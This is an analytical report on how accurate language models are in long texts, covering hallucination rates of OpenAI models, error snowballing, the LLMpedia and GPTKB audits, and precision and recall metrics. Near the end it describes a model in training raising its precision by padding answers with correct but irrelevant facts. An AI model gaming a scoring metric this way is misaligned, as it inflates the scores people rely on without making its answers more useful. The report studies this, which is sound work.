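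*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* had models separately judge claims from their own long texts. The models rejected some of their unsupported claims but also failed to recognize some supported ones as correct, so these judgments were not fully reliable. The number of unsupported claims could rise even when the models' judgments changed little, which the researchers think is probably a result of writing at length. This is some evidence that models put claims into long texts that they would not endorse separately. But recognizing a false claim is easier than supplying the right fact, so a model that rejects its own wrong date may not know the correct one.

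### Short and long scores for the same models

The results for OpenAI's 2025 models show that a short-answer score can be a poor predictor of accuracy in long texts. Two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the share of claims in long answers that OpenAI's checker found to be false. In each cell of the table, the first figure is without web search and the second is with it.

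| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

On SimpleQA without search, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly, o4-mini 24% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. These scores did not predict the models' error rates in biographies written without search, where gpt-5-thinking-mini had the same error rate as gpt-5-thinking and o4-mini's was ten times as high.

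The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA is a better guide for the two smaller models. Gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, largely because it declined about half of the questions. A model that declines questions it can't answer may also leave doubtful claims out of a biography. Two models are far too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. Still, the result fits the argument that rewarding only correct answers hides how much a model guesses.

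gpt-5-thinking-mini was less accurate on short questions than in long text, the reverse of the usual gap. It got more than half of its attempted SimpleQA answers wrong (26 out of 48), but less than 4% of its claims in biographies. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, while a model writing a biography can mostly choose facts that it knows. Long texts look unreliable compared with MMLU scores but very accurate compared with SimpleQA scores, so whether short-answer scores overstate accuracy in long text depends on the test.

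Accuracy also depends on the subject when every answer is long. Without search, o4-mini's error rate was 2.3% on concepts and 37.7% in biographies. Even the set of biographies didn't include the most obscure subjects a model might write about.

Search reduced errors in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and reduced them most in biographies. There it removed about 73% of the errors for gpt-5-thinking and 86% for o4-mini, and narrowed the gap between the two models from 34 points to about four. o3 made fewer errors than o4-mini without search, but slightly more with it. A ranking of how well models write from memory may therefore not hold when they can search.

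The errors that remain with search can't all come from missing knowledge, because the models could have looked up the facts. o4-mini's error rate on concepts rose from 2.3% to 3.1% with search, although a difference this small could be chance. A model may fail to search for a claim, find an unreliable page or misread a good one. The checker also makes mistakes, which could account for a large share of the measured errors when error rates are near 1%.

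## How much of the decline accumulated errors can explain

The two most detailed studies of snowballing in factual writing seem to disagree. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an error affects the claims after it only weakly and briefly, while Chakrabarti concludes that errors lead to more errors, especially in larger models. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure the effect in different units.

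### Two tests on GPT-4o

Zhao and colleagues gave each claim in GPT-4o's biographies a 0 if their checker found support for it and a 1 if not. They then calculated the correlation between the scores of claims one to eight places apart. For neighboring claims it was about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two claims are always right or wrong together. For claims farther apart, they could not distinguish the correlation from zero.

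The calculation compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so differences between easy and hard subjects can't produce the correlation, though they can in Chakrabarti's comparison. The calculation could still overstate snowballing, because one wrong date may make two overlapping claims from the same sentence false even if the first error didn't cause the second.

In another test, the researchers introduced an error into the first sentence of each biography, such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there.

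| Claims supported | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The rest of the biography was no less accurate after the planted error, though it averaged slightly fewer claims (58.6 instead of 60.4). This is good evidence against a large, lasting effect, but the test was too small to detect the brief effect that the correlation suggests. With a correlation of 0.1, one false claim would lead to about 0.11 more false claims in total, which would lower the accuracy of the next 60 claims by 0.2 percentage points. Each version had about 11,000 claims after the first sentence, so chance could easily change the result by half a percentage point.

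A wrong birth date is also a mild test of whether errors accumulate, because few later facts depend on it. A wrong occupation, such as calling an actor a judge, might have caused more errors later in the text.

### The same effect in different units

A simple model shows how the two studies could both be right. Let a be the chance that a claim is wrong if the previous one was right, and b the chance that it is wrong if the previous one was wrong. In a long text, the share of wrong claims settles at

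a / (1 − b + a).

The correlation between neighboring claims is b − a, and the relative risk that Chakrabarti reports is b / a. The table applies the model to both studies. It assumes an 8% error rate for GPT-4o, roughly the rate in the 200-word biographies. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it uses Chakrabarti's figures for responses with both supported and unsupported claims.

| | GPT-4o | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
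|---|---|---|
| Error rate after a correct claim (a) | 7.2% | 29.0% |
| Error rate after a wrong claim (b) | 17.2% | 49.6% |
| Correlation (b − a) | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Relative risk (b / a) | 2.4 | 1.71 |
| Long-run error rate | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| Extra errors due to snowballing | 0.8 points | 7.5 points |

The last row is the long-run error rate minus a, the error rate if no claim followed a wrong one. GPT-4o has the higher relative risk, but snowballing adds only about a tenth as many errors to its text as to the other model's, because GPT-4o rarely makes a first error.

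In the statistical model, the extra errors equal the long-run error rate multiplied by the correlation, so the correlation is also the share of all errors due to snowballing. That share is 10% for GPT-4o and 21% for Qwen3. It is also about a fifth for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but they make more errors overall, so snowballing adds about 12 and 10 percentage points to their error rates. Across the three Qwen3 sizes, larger models have a higher relative risk but fewer extra errors.

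The studies also differed in how the models chose each token. GPT-4o always used the most probable one, while Chakrabarti's models normally picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. This difference doesn't seem to matter much. On a set of 32 prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model had a relative risk of 1.80 with random choice and 1.66 without it.

These calculations are only an illustration. They assume that each claim depends only on the one before it, that a and b are the same for every subject and throughout the text, and that the whole difference between a and b is causal. The last assumption probably exaggerates snowballing for Qwen3, since hard subjects also produce runs of errors. The estimate also depends heavily on the mix of subjects, and including the responses that were entirely right or entirely wrong would raise it from 7.5 points to about 17.

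### Why a short-lived effect cannot cause a long decline

If each claim affects only the next one, the effect of snowballing errors on accuracy levels off within a few claims, so it can't explain the decline that Chakrabarti measured over whole responses. Under this assumption, GPT-4o's accuracy would drop by 0.8 points after the opening, about an eighth of the 6.3-point drop between the first sentence and the rest of the biography.

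An error could have a weaker effect that lasts much longer. Suppose each error raised the chance that each later claim was wrong by half a percentage point. The correlation between errors at any distance would be only about 0.005, far too small for Zhao and colleagues to detect. But a 60-claim biography with an 8% error rate contains about five errors, so its last claims would be roughly 2.5 percentage points less accurate. The planted-error test showed no sign of such an effect, but it can't firmly rule one out.

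Snowballing could also amplify the effect of facts exhaustion. Suppose a model turns to facts it knows less well, so that the error rate after a correct claim rises from 20% to 30%. If the correlation stays at 0.21, the overall error rate rises from 25% to 38%, which is 13 points instead of the 10 it would rise without snowballing. The two explanations are partly complementary, although most of the decline in this example comes from the harder facts.

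The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how much snowballing could explain in LLMpedia. About 32% of the checked claims on subjects with a Wikipedia page were unverifiable or refuted. Even if all of them were false, snowballing would account for only about 3 to 7 points at a correlation between 0.1 and 0.21, while the gap between the true rate and the MMLU score is more than 21 points. Nobody has measured this correlation in LLMpedia's articles, and it could be higher for GPT-5-mini on obscure subjects.

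### Errors passed from one article to another

LLMpedia takes each new subject from a link in an earlier article, but GPT-5-mini is never given that article when it writes the new one. Factual errors would therefore not carry over from one article to the next. If the article on Vannevar Bush gave the wrong year for his degree from Tufts University, for example, that would not affect the article on Tufts. Saeed and Razniewski's published prompts give the model only the subject's name, the section headings, a target length and instructions on style. The program uses information about the earlier article only to decide whether two similar names refer to the same subject.

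An invented name can still carry over. If an article links to an award that doesn't exist, the filter relies on GPT-5-mini's own judgment, with no outside check that the award exists. The filter rejected about 553,000 names, 99.9% of them because they were not proper named entities and the rest because of technical failures, so a plausible name for an imaginary award could easily pass. GPT-5-mini then gets the usual instructions on length and links, which don't cover what to do if it doesn't recognize the subject.

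Those links may lead to further inventions, but the size of the run limited how far these could spread. The program followed links from only about 174,000 of the 1.06 million subjects, adding an average of about six new subjects from each. Most subjects in the outer hops, where inventions are probably most common, therefore led to no new subjects.

Imaginary subjects can't explain much of the 68.4% true rate, because that rate covers only subjects with a Wikipedia page. They would hardly affect the false rate either, because the judge marks a claim false only when evidence contradicts it, and a website is unlikely to contradict the founding date of an award that doesn't exist. They would mostly add to the subjects without a Wikipedia page or any usable evidence.

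How far inventions spread also depends on the model. Giordano and Razniewski repeated their crawl on ancient Babylon twice with each of five models besides GPT-4.1-mini. The crawls with gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 ended on their own after about an hour, with fewer than 1,000 named subjects. The Llama 4 Scout crawl was still running after 96 hours, with about 440,000 subjects and 2.5 million statements, most of them hallucinated. The crawl with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had reached 190,000 subjects. Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king, and the program treated each longer name as a new subject.

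In these crawls, an invented name became the next prompt, so inventions could multiply without the model rereading anything it had written. It is unclear whether this happened in LLMpedia, because the Babylon test did not include GPT-5-mini, and a crawl with no topic limit could continue for a very long time even if every subject were real.

### Long tasks in which a model sees its earlier answers

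In the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used, even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse as the share of planted errors in their history rose. With an error-free history, the same models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect after 100 turns. Telling models to check their own answers helped only partly, while removing earlier answers from the prompt reduced the problem. LLMpedia similarly starts every article without the text of the others.

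Reasoning, which protected the Qwen3 models from planted errors, also helped with long calculations in a single answer. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could not reach that accuracy with more than six. Current reasoning models may therefore avoid most snowballing in tasks like this, though not necessarily when they write from memory.

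Whether a model repeats an earlier error seems to depend on whether it needs the earlier answer. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 400 records, one at a time, with reasoning turned off. For each record, the model had to give the record's number in the sequence, copy a code in capital letters and add two integers. In 20 ordinary runs, it never miscounted. Serval then increased the count by 10 in one of the model's earlier answers, and in all 20 runs the model continued counting from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

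In another test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. This made the count, which depends on the previous answer, wrong in 5,072 of 8,000 answers. The codes and sums, which depend only on the current record, had an error rate of 0.58%, compared with 0.77% without the extra text. The results don't rule out a modest increase in code and sum errors, but the effect on the count was far larger.

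Most facts in a biography are more like the sums, because a model can recall each one without using the others. Some depend on earlier facts, as in the count. A model that has given the wrong birth year may calculate the wrong age at death, and one that has confused two people with the same name may continue with the wrong person's career. Such dependent facts are the minority, which could explain why snowballing is strong in arithmetic but weak in GPT-4o's biographies.

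Newer models may also differ in how much earlier wrong answers affect them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on spatial reasoning problems with and without two wrong answers earlier in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on a problem without the errors correlated only weakly with accuracy with them (0.13). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correlation was 0.52, so the problems it did best on without the errors tended to be the ones it did best on with them. These correlations don't show how far accuracy fell, since a model with a high correlation could still do worse on every problem.

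### A test on current models

Serval measured the risk of an error at each step using only runs with no earlier error of the same kind, so earlier errors of that kind can't explain a rise in the risk. When the model had to recognize codes it had seen before, the risk still rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step after the halfway point. One cause was that codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which were harder to recognize, could appear only late in the run. The model also became more likely to report new codes as repeats.

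The same calculation would work for biographies. If the tenth claim is wrong more often than the second, even in biographies with no errors before the tenth, snowballing can't be the reason. Biographies that remain free of errors tend to be about easier subjects, which should make any rise in the error rate look smaller than it is. Zhao and colleagues and Chakrabarti both have the claim-by-claim verdicts needed for this test.

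A more decisive experiment would correct a current model's errors as it writes. A program would replace each false claim with the correct fact and let the model continue. In a second version, the program would leave the errors in place and replace an equal number of correct claims with other correct ones, to control for the effect of interrupting the text. Both versions would have to cover the same topics in the same order. The likely cause of the decline would be harder facts if accuracy still fell in the corrected text, and snowballing if it didn't. Running the experiment with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning helps when a model writes from memory.

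Such an experiment would need to be larger than Zhao and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o, which used 183 biographies. At an error rate of about 9%, reliably detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes roughly 50,000 claims per version, or about 860 biographies of 60 claims each, and more if errors cluster in particular biographies.

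## Whether claims that no source can settle are true

Snowballing and facts exhaustion should both leave false claims in a long text, but Wikipedia contradicted only 1.2% of the claims in the random sample from GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia. It confirmed 68.4% and neither confirmed nor contradicted 30.5%. GPT-5-mini may write about as accurately as benchmark scores suggest if most of these unsettled claims are true, but if nearly all of them are made up, almost a third of what it writes is wrong.

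### The range of possible accuracy

Let q be the share of unverifiable claims that are true. If the judge made no mistakes, the share of all claims that are true is

supported + q × unverifiable.

In the random sample, accuracy is 68.4% + q × 30.5%, where q is the share of unverifiable claims that are true. Accuracy is 68.4% if all of those claims are false, 90% if about 71% of them are true, and 98.9% if all of them are true. The table repeats the calculation for other samples from the same encyclopedia.

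| Sample | Accuracy if all unverifiable claims are false | Accuracy if all are true | Share that must be true to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily edited Wikipedia subjects | 86.0% | 99.3% | 30% |
| Hop 3 | 80.3% | 99.4% | 51% |
| Random sample, Wikipedia page | 68.4% | 98.9% | 71% |
| Random sample, other websites only | 57.6% | 99.4% | 78% |
| Hop 6 | 56.0% | 99.0% | 79% |

The upper limit is about 99% in every sample because refuted claims are rare. The lower limit varies widely, and at hop 6 the range is 43 points wide. The check is therefore least informative about obscure subjects, which fixed questions tend to leave out.

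Both limits correspond to scoring rules that researchers use. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, raters mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and otherwise mark it true. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) counts claims without support from trustworthy sources as hallucinations. GPT-5-mini's articles would score about 99% under the first rule and 68% under the second.

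### Obscure facts or inventions

Saeed and Razniewski have taken two positions on the unverifiable claims. Their main paper concludes that the model is "not asserting more falsehoods at depth" and that its knowledge extends beyond the evidence. The abstract of their September 2026 companion paper is more cautious, stating that these claims are either rarely documented knowledge or plausible hallucination and that the evidence is insufficient to determine which. But the body of the companion paper repeats the main paper's conclusion.

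The cautious version is better supported because the false rate counts only errors that a page contradicts. A page that gives someone's birth year will contradict a wrong one, but it will seldom contradict an invented award or job, since pages rarely list awards a person didn't win or jobs they didn't hold. A short page will contradict even fewer errors.

The measured false rate can therefore stay steady even when errors increase greatly. If 6% of the claims at hop 3 were false and Wikipedia contradicted 10% of those, the false rate would be 0.6%, as measured. If 25% of the claims at hop 6 were false but the shorter pages contradicted only 4% of those, the false rate would be 1.0%, also as measured. Nobody has measured how often Wikipedia contradicts a false claim at either distance.

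The human review of the judge can't show whether these claims are true either. The reviewer agreed with 31 of 33 "unverifiable" verdicts but worked from the same evidence as the judge, so the agreement shows only that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted those claims.

There are also good reasons to think that many of the claims are true. Short pages leave out a lot, and other websites confirmed five of the six claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics that Wikipedia couldn't settle. The articles on heavily edited subjects, which Saeed and Razniewski checked against both kinds of source, show the same pattern on a larger scale. Other websites left 23.0% of the claims unsettled, while Wikipedia left 13.3%. Switching from the websites to Wikipedia raised the share of claims found true by 9.7 points and the share found false by just 0.1, so nearly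 all of the net gain in settled claims came from supported ones. However, GPT-5-mini probably knows these subjects well, and its unconfirmed claims about a village may be much less reliable.

Text written by people also contains many claims that a checker can't confirm. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) found that about 27% of the claims they examined in the body of Wikipedia articles about notable people had no support in the publicly accessible sources the articles cited. Those claims aren't necessarily false, and the same caution applies to the similar figure for a language model, 30.5%. The two checks used different evidence, so the similarity between the figures means little in itself.

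The lowest accuracy in the range, 68.4%, is unlikely. Wikipedia confirmed 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims on heavily edited subjects. If 95% of all its claims on those subjects were true, Wikipedia confirmed about 91% of the true ones. Pages on ordinary subjects tend to be shorter and should confirm a smaller share. Even if they also confirmed 91%, about 76% of the claims in the random sample would have to be true for Wikipedia to confirm 68.4%. The 95% is an assumption, and at 90% the minimum would be about 72%.

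### What a wider search finds

A claim's verdict depends heavily on which sources the checker searches. Zhao and colleagues compared two methods with human fact-checkers on 786 claims. The method that used only Wikipedia agreed with the humans on 70% of the claims, and the one that added a web search agreed on 89%, a net gain of about 150 claims.

More searching does not always help. SAFE searched more than the second method but agreed with the human checkers less often. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates. They also suggest that short web page extracts can mislead a judge without context.

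In an earlier and much smaller test, Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and searched the rest of the web for evidence. They found support for only three. If the same share (10%) of GPT-5-mini's unverifiable claims were true, its accuracy in the random sample would be about 71%.

With only 30 claims, the share with support could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, which would put GPT-5-mini's accuracy between 69% and 77%. That range is probably too low, because ChatGPT in 2023 was weaker than GPT-5-mini, and because FActScore's unsupported claims include those that Wikipedia contradicts, which LLMpedia counts separately. But the test covers the kind of subject that matters most here, and it shows that a wider search doesn't necessarily find support for an unconfirmed claim.

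### The audit of GPTKB v1.5

*GPTKB v1.5*, a larger collection of statements, has a much higher false rate than LLMpedia. It contains 100 million three-part statements about 6.1 million subjects, collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the same kind of crawl. An automatic check of 1,000 random statements found 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. It also found that 11.3% of the subjects were unverifiable, meaning that a web search did not confirm that they exist.

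In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), a program checks a statement by searching the web for its subject and object together, such as a person and the prize they supposedly won. It passes extracts from the first five pages to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which must label the statement based on the extracts and not on its own knowledge.

GPT-4.1 has a published MMLU score of 90.2%, so this audit allows a comparison that LLMpedia doesn't. For this one model, accuracy in the audit is about 15 points lower than the MMLU score, or 10 points lower if plausible statements count as true. Text length can't explain this gap, because the audited statements are short database entries.

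GPTKB v1.5's false rate of 19.5% is about 16 times LLMpedia's 1.2%, and much of the difference probably comes from the labels. LLMpedia's judge must label a claim unverifiable when the evidence doesn't address it. The nearest label in GPTKB v1.5 is "plausible", which its judge used for only one statement in twenty, so the judge probably labeled some unconfirmed statements false. When people checked 100 statements, they found 75% correct and 14% incorrect, and could not decide on the rest, mostly because parts of the statements made no sense. With so few statements, the difference between 14% and 19.5% could be due to chance.

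The results for the original GPTKB also suggest that the labels are unstable. Hu and colleagues used the same judge model on statements from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, with "implausible" as a fourth label, and got 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. Counting plausible statements as true would raise that model's accuracy from 31% to 92%. The judge in the later audit probably labelled many statements "false" that the earlier one would have called plausible, since a stronger model is unlikely to make almost three times as many false statements.

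The searches also differ. LLMpedia looks up only the subject, while GPTKB's search includes the object, so it can find errors that the subject's own page doesn't reveal. For example, one statement listed William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but Ghosh and colleagues note that he served the 17th. A page about McKinley could reveal that mistake even if the district's page didn't mention him.

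Some errors came from building the database and wouldn't appear in an article written in sentences. To reduce duplicates, a program merged relations with similar names, and it sometimes merged the wrong ones. For example, one entry for the television series *Connections* gives its "method" as tt0078588, which is its identification number in a film database.

Ghosh and colleagues also checked statements by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. Of these, 32 gave the wrong object for a real subject, as in the McKinley case. Nine had subjects that were nonexistent, ambiguous or obscure, and nine had dubious relations like the one for *Connections*. At most 18 of the 50 could have been true. If the same proportion held for LLMpedia's unverifiable claims, GPT-5-mini's accuracy would be no higher than about 79%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5-mini, because LLMpedia's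 judge would have classed some of the 32 as refuted rather than unverifiable.

The audit's results are more favorable for rarely documented subjects. Ghosh and colleagues checked about 100 statements at each distance from the starting subject. The share of subjects in Wikidata, a database run by the same foundation as Wikipedia, averaged 43% and fell with distance, but the share of true statements stayed about the same. They conclude that GPT-4.1's knowledge extends well into obscure subjects.

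This is evidence that LLMpedia's decline between hop 1 and hop 6 comes partly from thin Wikipedia pages, since no such decline appeared when the check searched the whole web for each statement. But with 100 statements per level, the margin of error is about eight points, so the check could have missed a moderate decline. The tasks also differ. GPTKB's method calls for fewer statements about less popular subjects, and GPT-4.1 gave 16 per subject on average. GPT-5-mini had to write a full article even when it had little information about the subject, and its first 120,000 articles averaged 885 words. In the original GPTKB, built from a weaker model, accuracy did fall with distance, from 38% over the first five levels to 31% overall.

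### Results from GPT-5 models

In the newer paper *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-5.1, from the model family that wrote LLMpedia, to produce 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million subjects. Each subject has a short description to distinguish, for example, the city of Munich from the film *Munich*. Human checkers with web search results confirmed 94.5% of 200 statements. An automatic check that could search the web confirmed 92.8% of 1,000 statements and found 0.5% false.

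A model's statements from memory about subjects it chose itself can therefore be more than 90% accurate. Most of these subjects are obscure, and about 84% occur fewer than five times in the database. Over a third are missing from Wikidata, but the checkers confirmed that 90.5% of those missing subjects exist and found no supporting evidence for 4.6%.

*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that when the judge did not see the descriptions, the automatic true rate fell from 92.8% to 80.0% and the false rate rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. The judge evidently rejected or failed to confirm many correct statements because it lacked the information to identify their subjects. LLMpedia's search uses only a subject's name, so it could retrieve the page of a different person or town with the same name. The judge may therefore have compared some of GPT-5-mini's correct claims with the wrong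 page and labeled them unverifiable.

GPT-5.1 is a stronger model than GPT-5-mini, so its accuracy doesn't apply to GPT-5-mini. But Hu and colleagues compared the two before choosing a model, judging samples of 200 statements by hand without descriptions. They found 83.5% of GPT-5.1's statements true and 70.5% of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5.1's score was 11 points higher in the later human check, which used descriptions. If GPT-5-mini's score rose by a similar amount, it would be about 81% or 82%.

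If GPT-5-mini's articles were that accurate, about 43% of the unverifiable claims in LLMpedia's random sample would be true, compared with the 71% needed for 90% accuracy. This estimate is rough because it assumes that descriptions help both models equally and that articles are as accurate as lists of statements. It is still the most relevant evidence available, since it comes from the same model and people did the checking. It suggests that some of the unverifiable claims are true and others are invented, and that GPT-5-mini's long texts are less accurate than a 90% benchmark score, but by less than 21 points.

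### Tests that could narrow the range

The most direct test would be for people with full access to the web and libraries to check a random sample of the unverifiable claims. Saeed and Razniewski have published every verdict, and their random sample should contain roughly 1,700 such claims on subjects with a Wikipedia page. Checking 400 of these would be enough to estimate the proportion of true claims among them to within about five percentage points, and GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy to within about 1.5 points.

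Some claims would remain unsettled, but the range would still be much narrower. If the checkers found 200 of the 400 claims true and 80 false, and could not decide on the other 120, accuracy would be between 84% and 93%, compared with the present range of 68% to 99%.

Such a study would also need to test its checkers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Some were hidden test claims with known answers, and four-fifths of those contained planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence that AI checkers had submitted against the existing verdicts. Encyclopedia claims are simpler, but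 a checker looking for a village's founding date could also miss a source or accept a bad one.

Grouping the existing verdicts by the length of the Wikipedia page would take less work. If short pages caused the decline, subjects with equally long pages should have similar unverifiable rates at hop 3 and hop 6. A higher rate at hop 6 would suggest that GPT-5-mini invents more about obscure subjects. It would not prove this, because pages of the same length can cover different things. For example, a page that consists mostly of election results is little help in checking claims about a town's history.

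For comparison, researchers could also run the same check on entries about similarly obscure subjects from specialist reference works written by people. Nearly all the claims in those entries would be true, so the unverifiable rate would show how much Wikipedia leaves out. If that rate were also about 30%, Wikipedia's omissions alone could explain the rate in GPT-5-mini's articles.

Researchers could also measure how often the check catches false claims by changing some true claims into false ones, mixing them with the originals and counting how many of the false ones the judge refutes. At hop 6, the judge refuted 1.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims. If it caught 10% of the planted errors, that would imply that about 10% of the model's claims there were false. If it caught only 3%, the share would be about a third. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's own, because an altered birth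 date is much easier to contradict than an invented award.

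## Whether precision or coverage tells more about accuracy

"Coverage" can refer to the evidence or to the answer. Evidence coverage is the share of subjects or claims for which the chosen sources hold usable evidence. Answer coverage, or recall, is the share of the facts an answer should contain that appear in it. One can be high while the other is low. An article on Vannevar Bush might consist of three well-documented sentences and omit his wartime work, so a checker could settle every claim even though recall was low. An article on a village might have high recall because it includes everything on the village's short Wikipedia page, but if it also adds forty claims that no source mentions, a checker could settle few of its claims.

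### When the sources cover less

Between hop 1 and hop 6 of LLMpedia, precision falls by 1.4 points and the true rate by 38. The two ratios are linked by

true rate = share of claims settled × precision,

where a claim is settled if the evidence either confirms or contradicts it. The share settled falls from 96% to 57%. If only precision had changed, the true rate would have dropped from 94% to about 93%. The rest of the decline comes from claims that Wikipedia does not settle, which precision leaves out.

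The claims that a Wikipedia page can confirm or refute are probably not typical. A short page tends to give a birthplace, an occupation and a few dates, and a model is more likely to have learned these than the details the page omits. GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics has 100% precision against Wikipedia, but this is based on only four of its ten claims. The score would be the same if the other six were invented.

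The argument against using the true rate to judge accuracy is that it also depends on how much the sources cover. When Saeed and Razniewski checked the articles on heavily edited subjects against other websites instead of Wikipedia, the true rate was almost ten percentage points lower, while precision stayed at about 99%.

Other models show an even larger effect. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods for improving accuracy. They checked the biographies these models wrote by web search, then against each person's Wikipedia article alone. With the switch to Wikipedia, the share of claims rated true fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote full-length answers, and the ranking of those models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.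 Changing the source affected the scores more than changing the training method did.

Precision measures how often a text conflicts with a source on points that the source covers. Low precision is a clear sign of inaccuracy, but high precision is only weak evidence of accuracy if the source covers little. The true rate measures how much of a text a reader could confirm with a given source, so comparing true rates is fair only when the subjects and the evidence are the same.

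Saeed and Razniewski compared models on the same subjects and found that GPT-5-mini's true rate was 9.5 points above Llama-3.3-70B's, but its precision was only 3.3 points higher. Short pages can't explain the gap in the true rate because the judge used the same pages for both models. Llama made more claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, either because it invents more or because it picks less well-documented details. The true rate reflects this difference, which precision mostly misses, but it doesn't identify the cause.

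### Counting the facts in an answer

Neither ratio penalizes omissions, and recall is hard to measure because an open-ended request comes with no list of facts that the answer should contain. The paper that introduced SAFE avoided this problem by choosing a number, K, of supported claims that would count as a complete answer. For a text with S supported claims out of T, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) give the formulas in *FACTREASONER* as

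P = S / T

R_K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K).

P is the true rate, which these papers call precision. R_K is recall at K, which stops rising once the answer has K supported claims. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The table shows three hypothetical answers with K = 50.

| Answer | True rate | Recall at 50 | F1@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, all supported | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
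| 60 claims, 54 supported | 90% | 100% | 0.95 |
| 50 claims, 18 supported | 36% | 36% | 0.36 |

The answer with 60 claims scores almost three times as high as the one with ten, even though six of its claims are unsupported. That seems reasonable for a request that calls for detail. It is harder to defend scoring the last answer, which is mostly unsupported, above the one with ten correct claims.

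This happens because F1@K rewards guessing in short answers. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (K + T), so another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above S / (K + T), which is half the current score. For the ten-claim answer, this threshold is 17%. Adding 40 claims, each with a 20% chance of being supported, would give about 18 supported claims out of 50, as in the last row. Once an answer has K supported claims, a new claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the share of existing claims that are supported.

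The choice of K is also rather arbitrary. Researchers usually set it to the median number of claims that a group of models produced on the same prompts, so it reflects how much those models tend to write, which may not be how much a reader needs. With K = 10 instead of 50, the ten-claim answer above would score 1.0 and beat the 60-claim answer. Published values include 20 and 32 for FActScore's biographies and 64 and 100 for LongFact. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead.

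A model can easily raise its precision, the share of its claims that are true, by padding its answers. When Chen and colleagues asked a model they were training who Leon Wildes is, it answered that he is an immigration attorney, then added many correct facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues found correct but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies from each model that wrote full-length answers. When they stopped giving credit for such claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on a set of general requests. These reductions are upper limits, because human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the automatic filter's decisions to remove a claim as irrelevant.

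### Checking an answer against a list of facts

A more direct way to measure recall is to build a list of expected facts for each request. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) do this in *Beyond Precision*. Their program retrieves documents on the subject, has a language model extract short facts from them, and merges duplicates. A judge model then rates every fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request (r) and for how central it is to the subject (s). The fact's importance is

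α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4,

where α and β set the weight of each rating. Ordinary recall is the share of listed facts that the answer states or clearly implies. Weighted recall is the total importance of those facts divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

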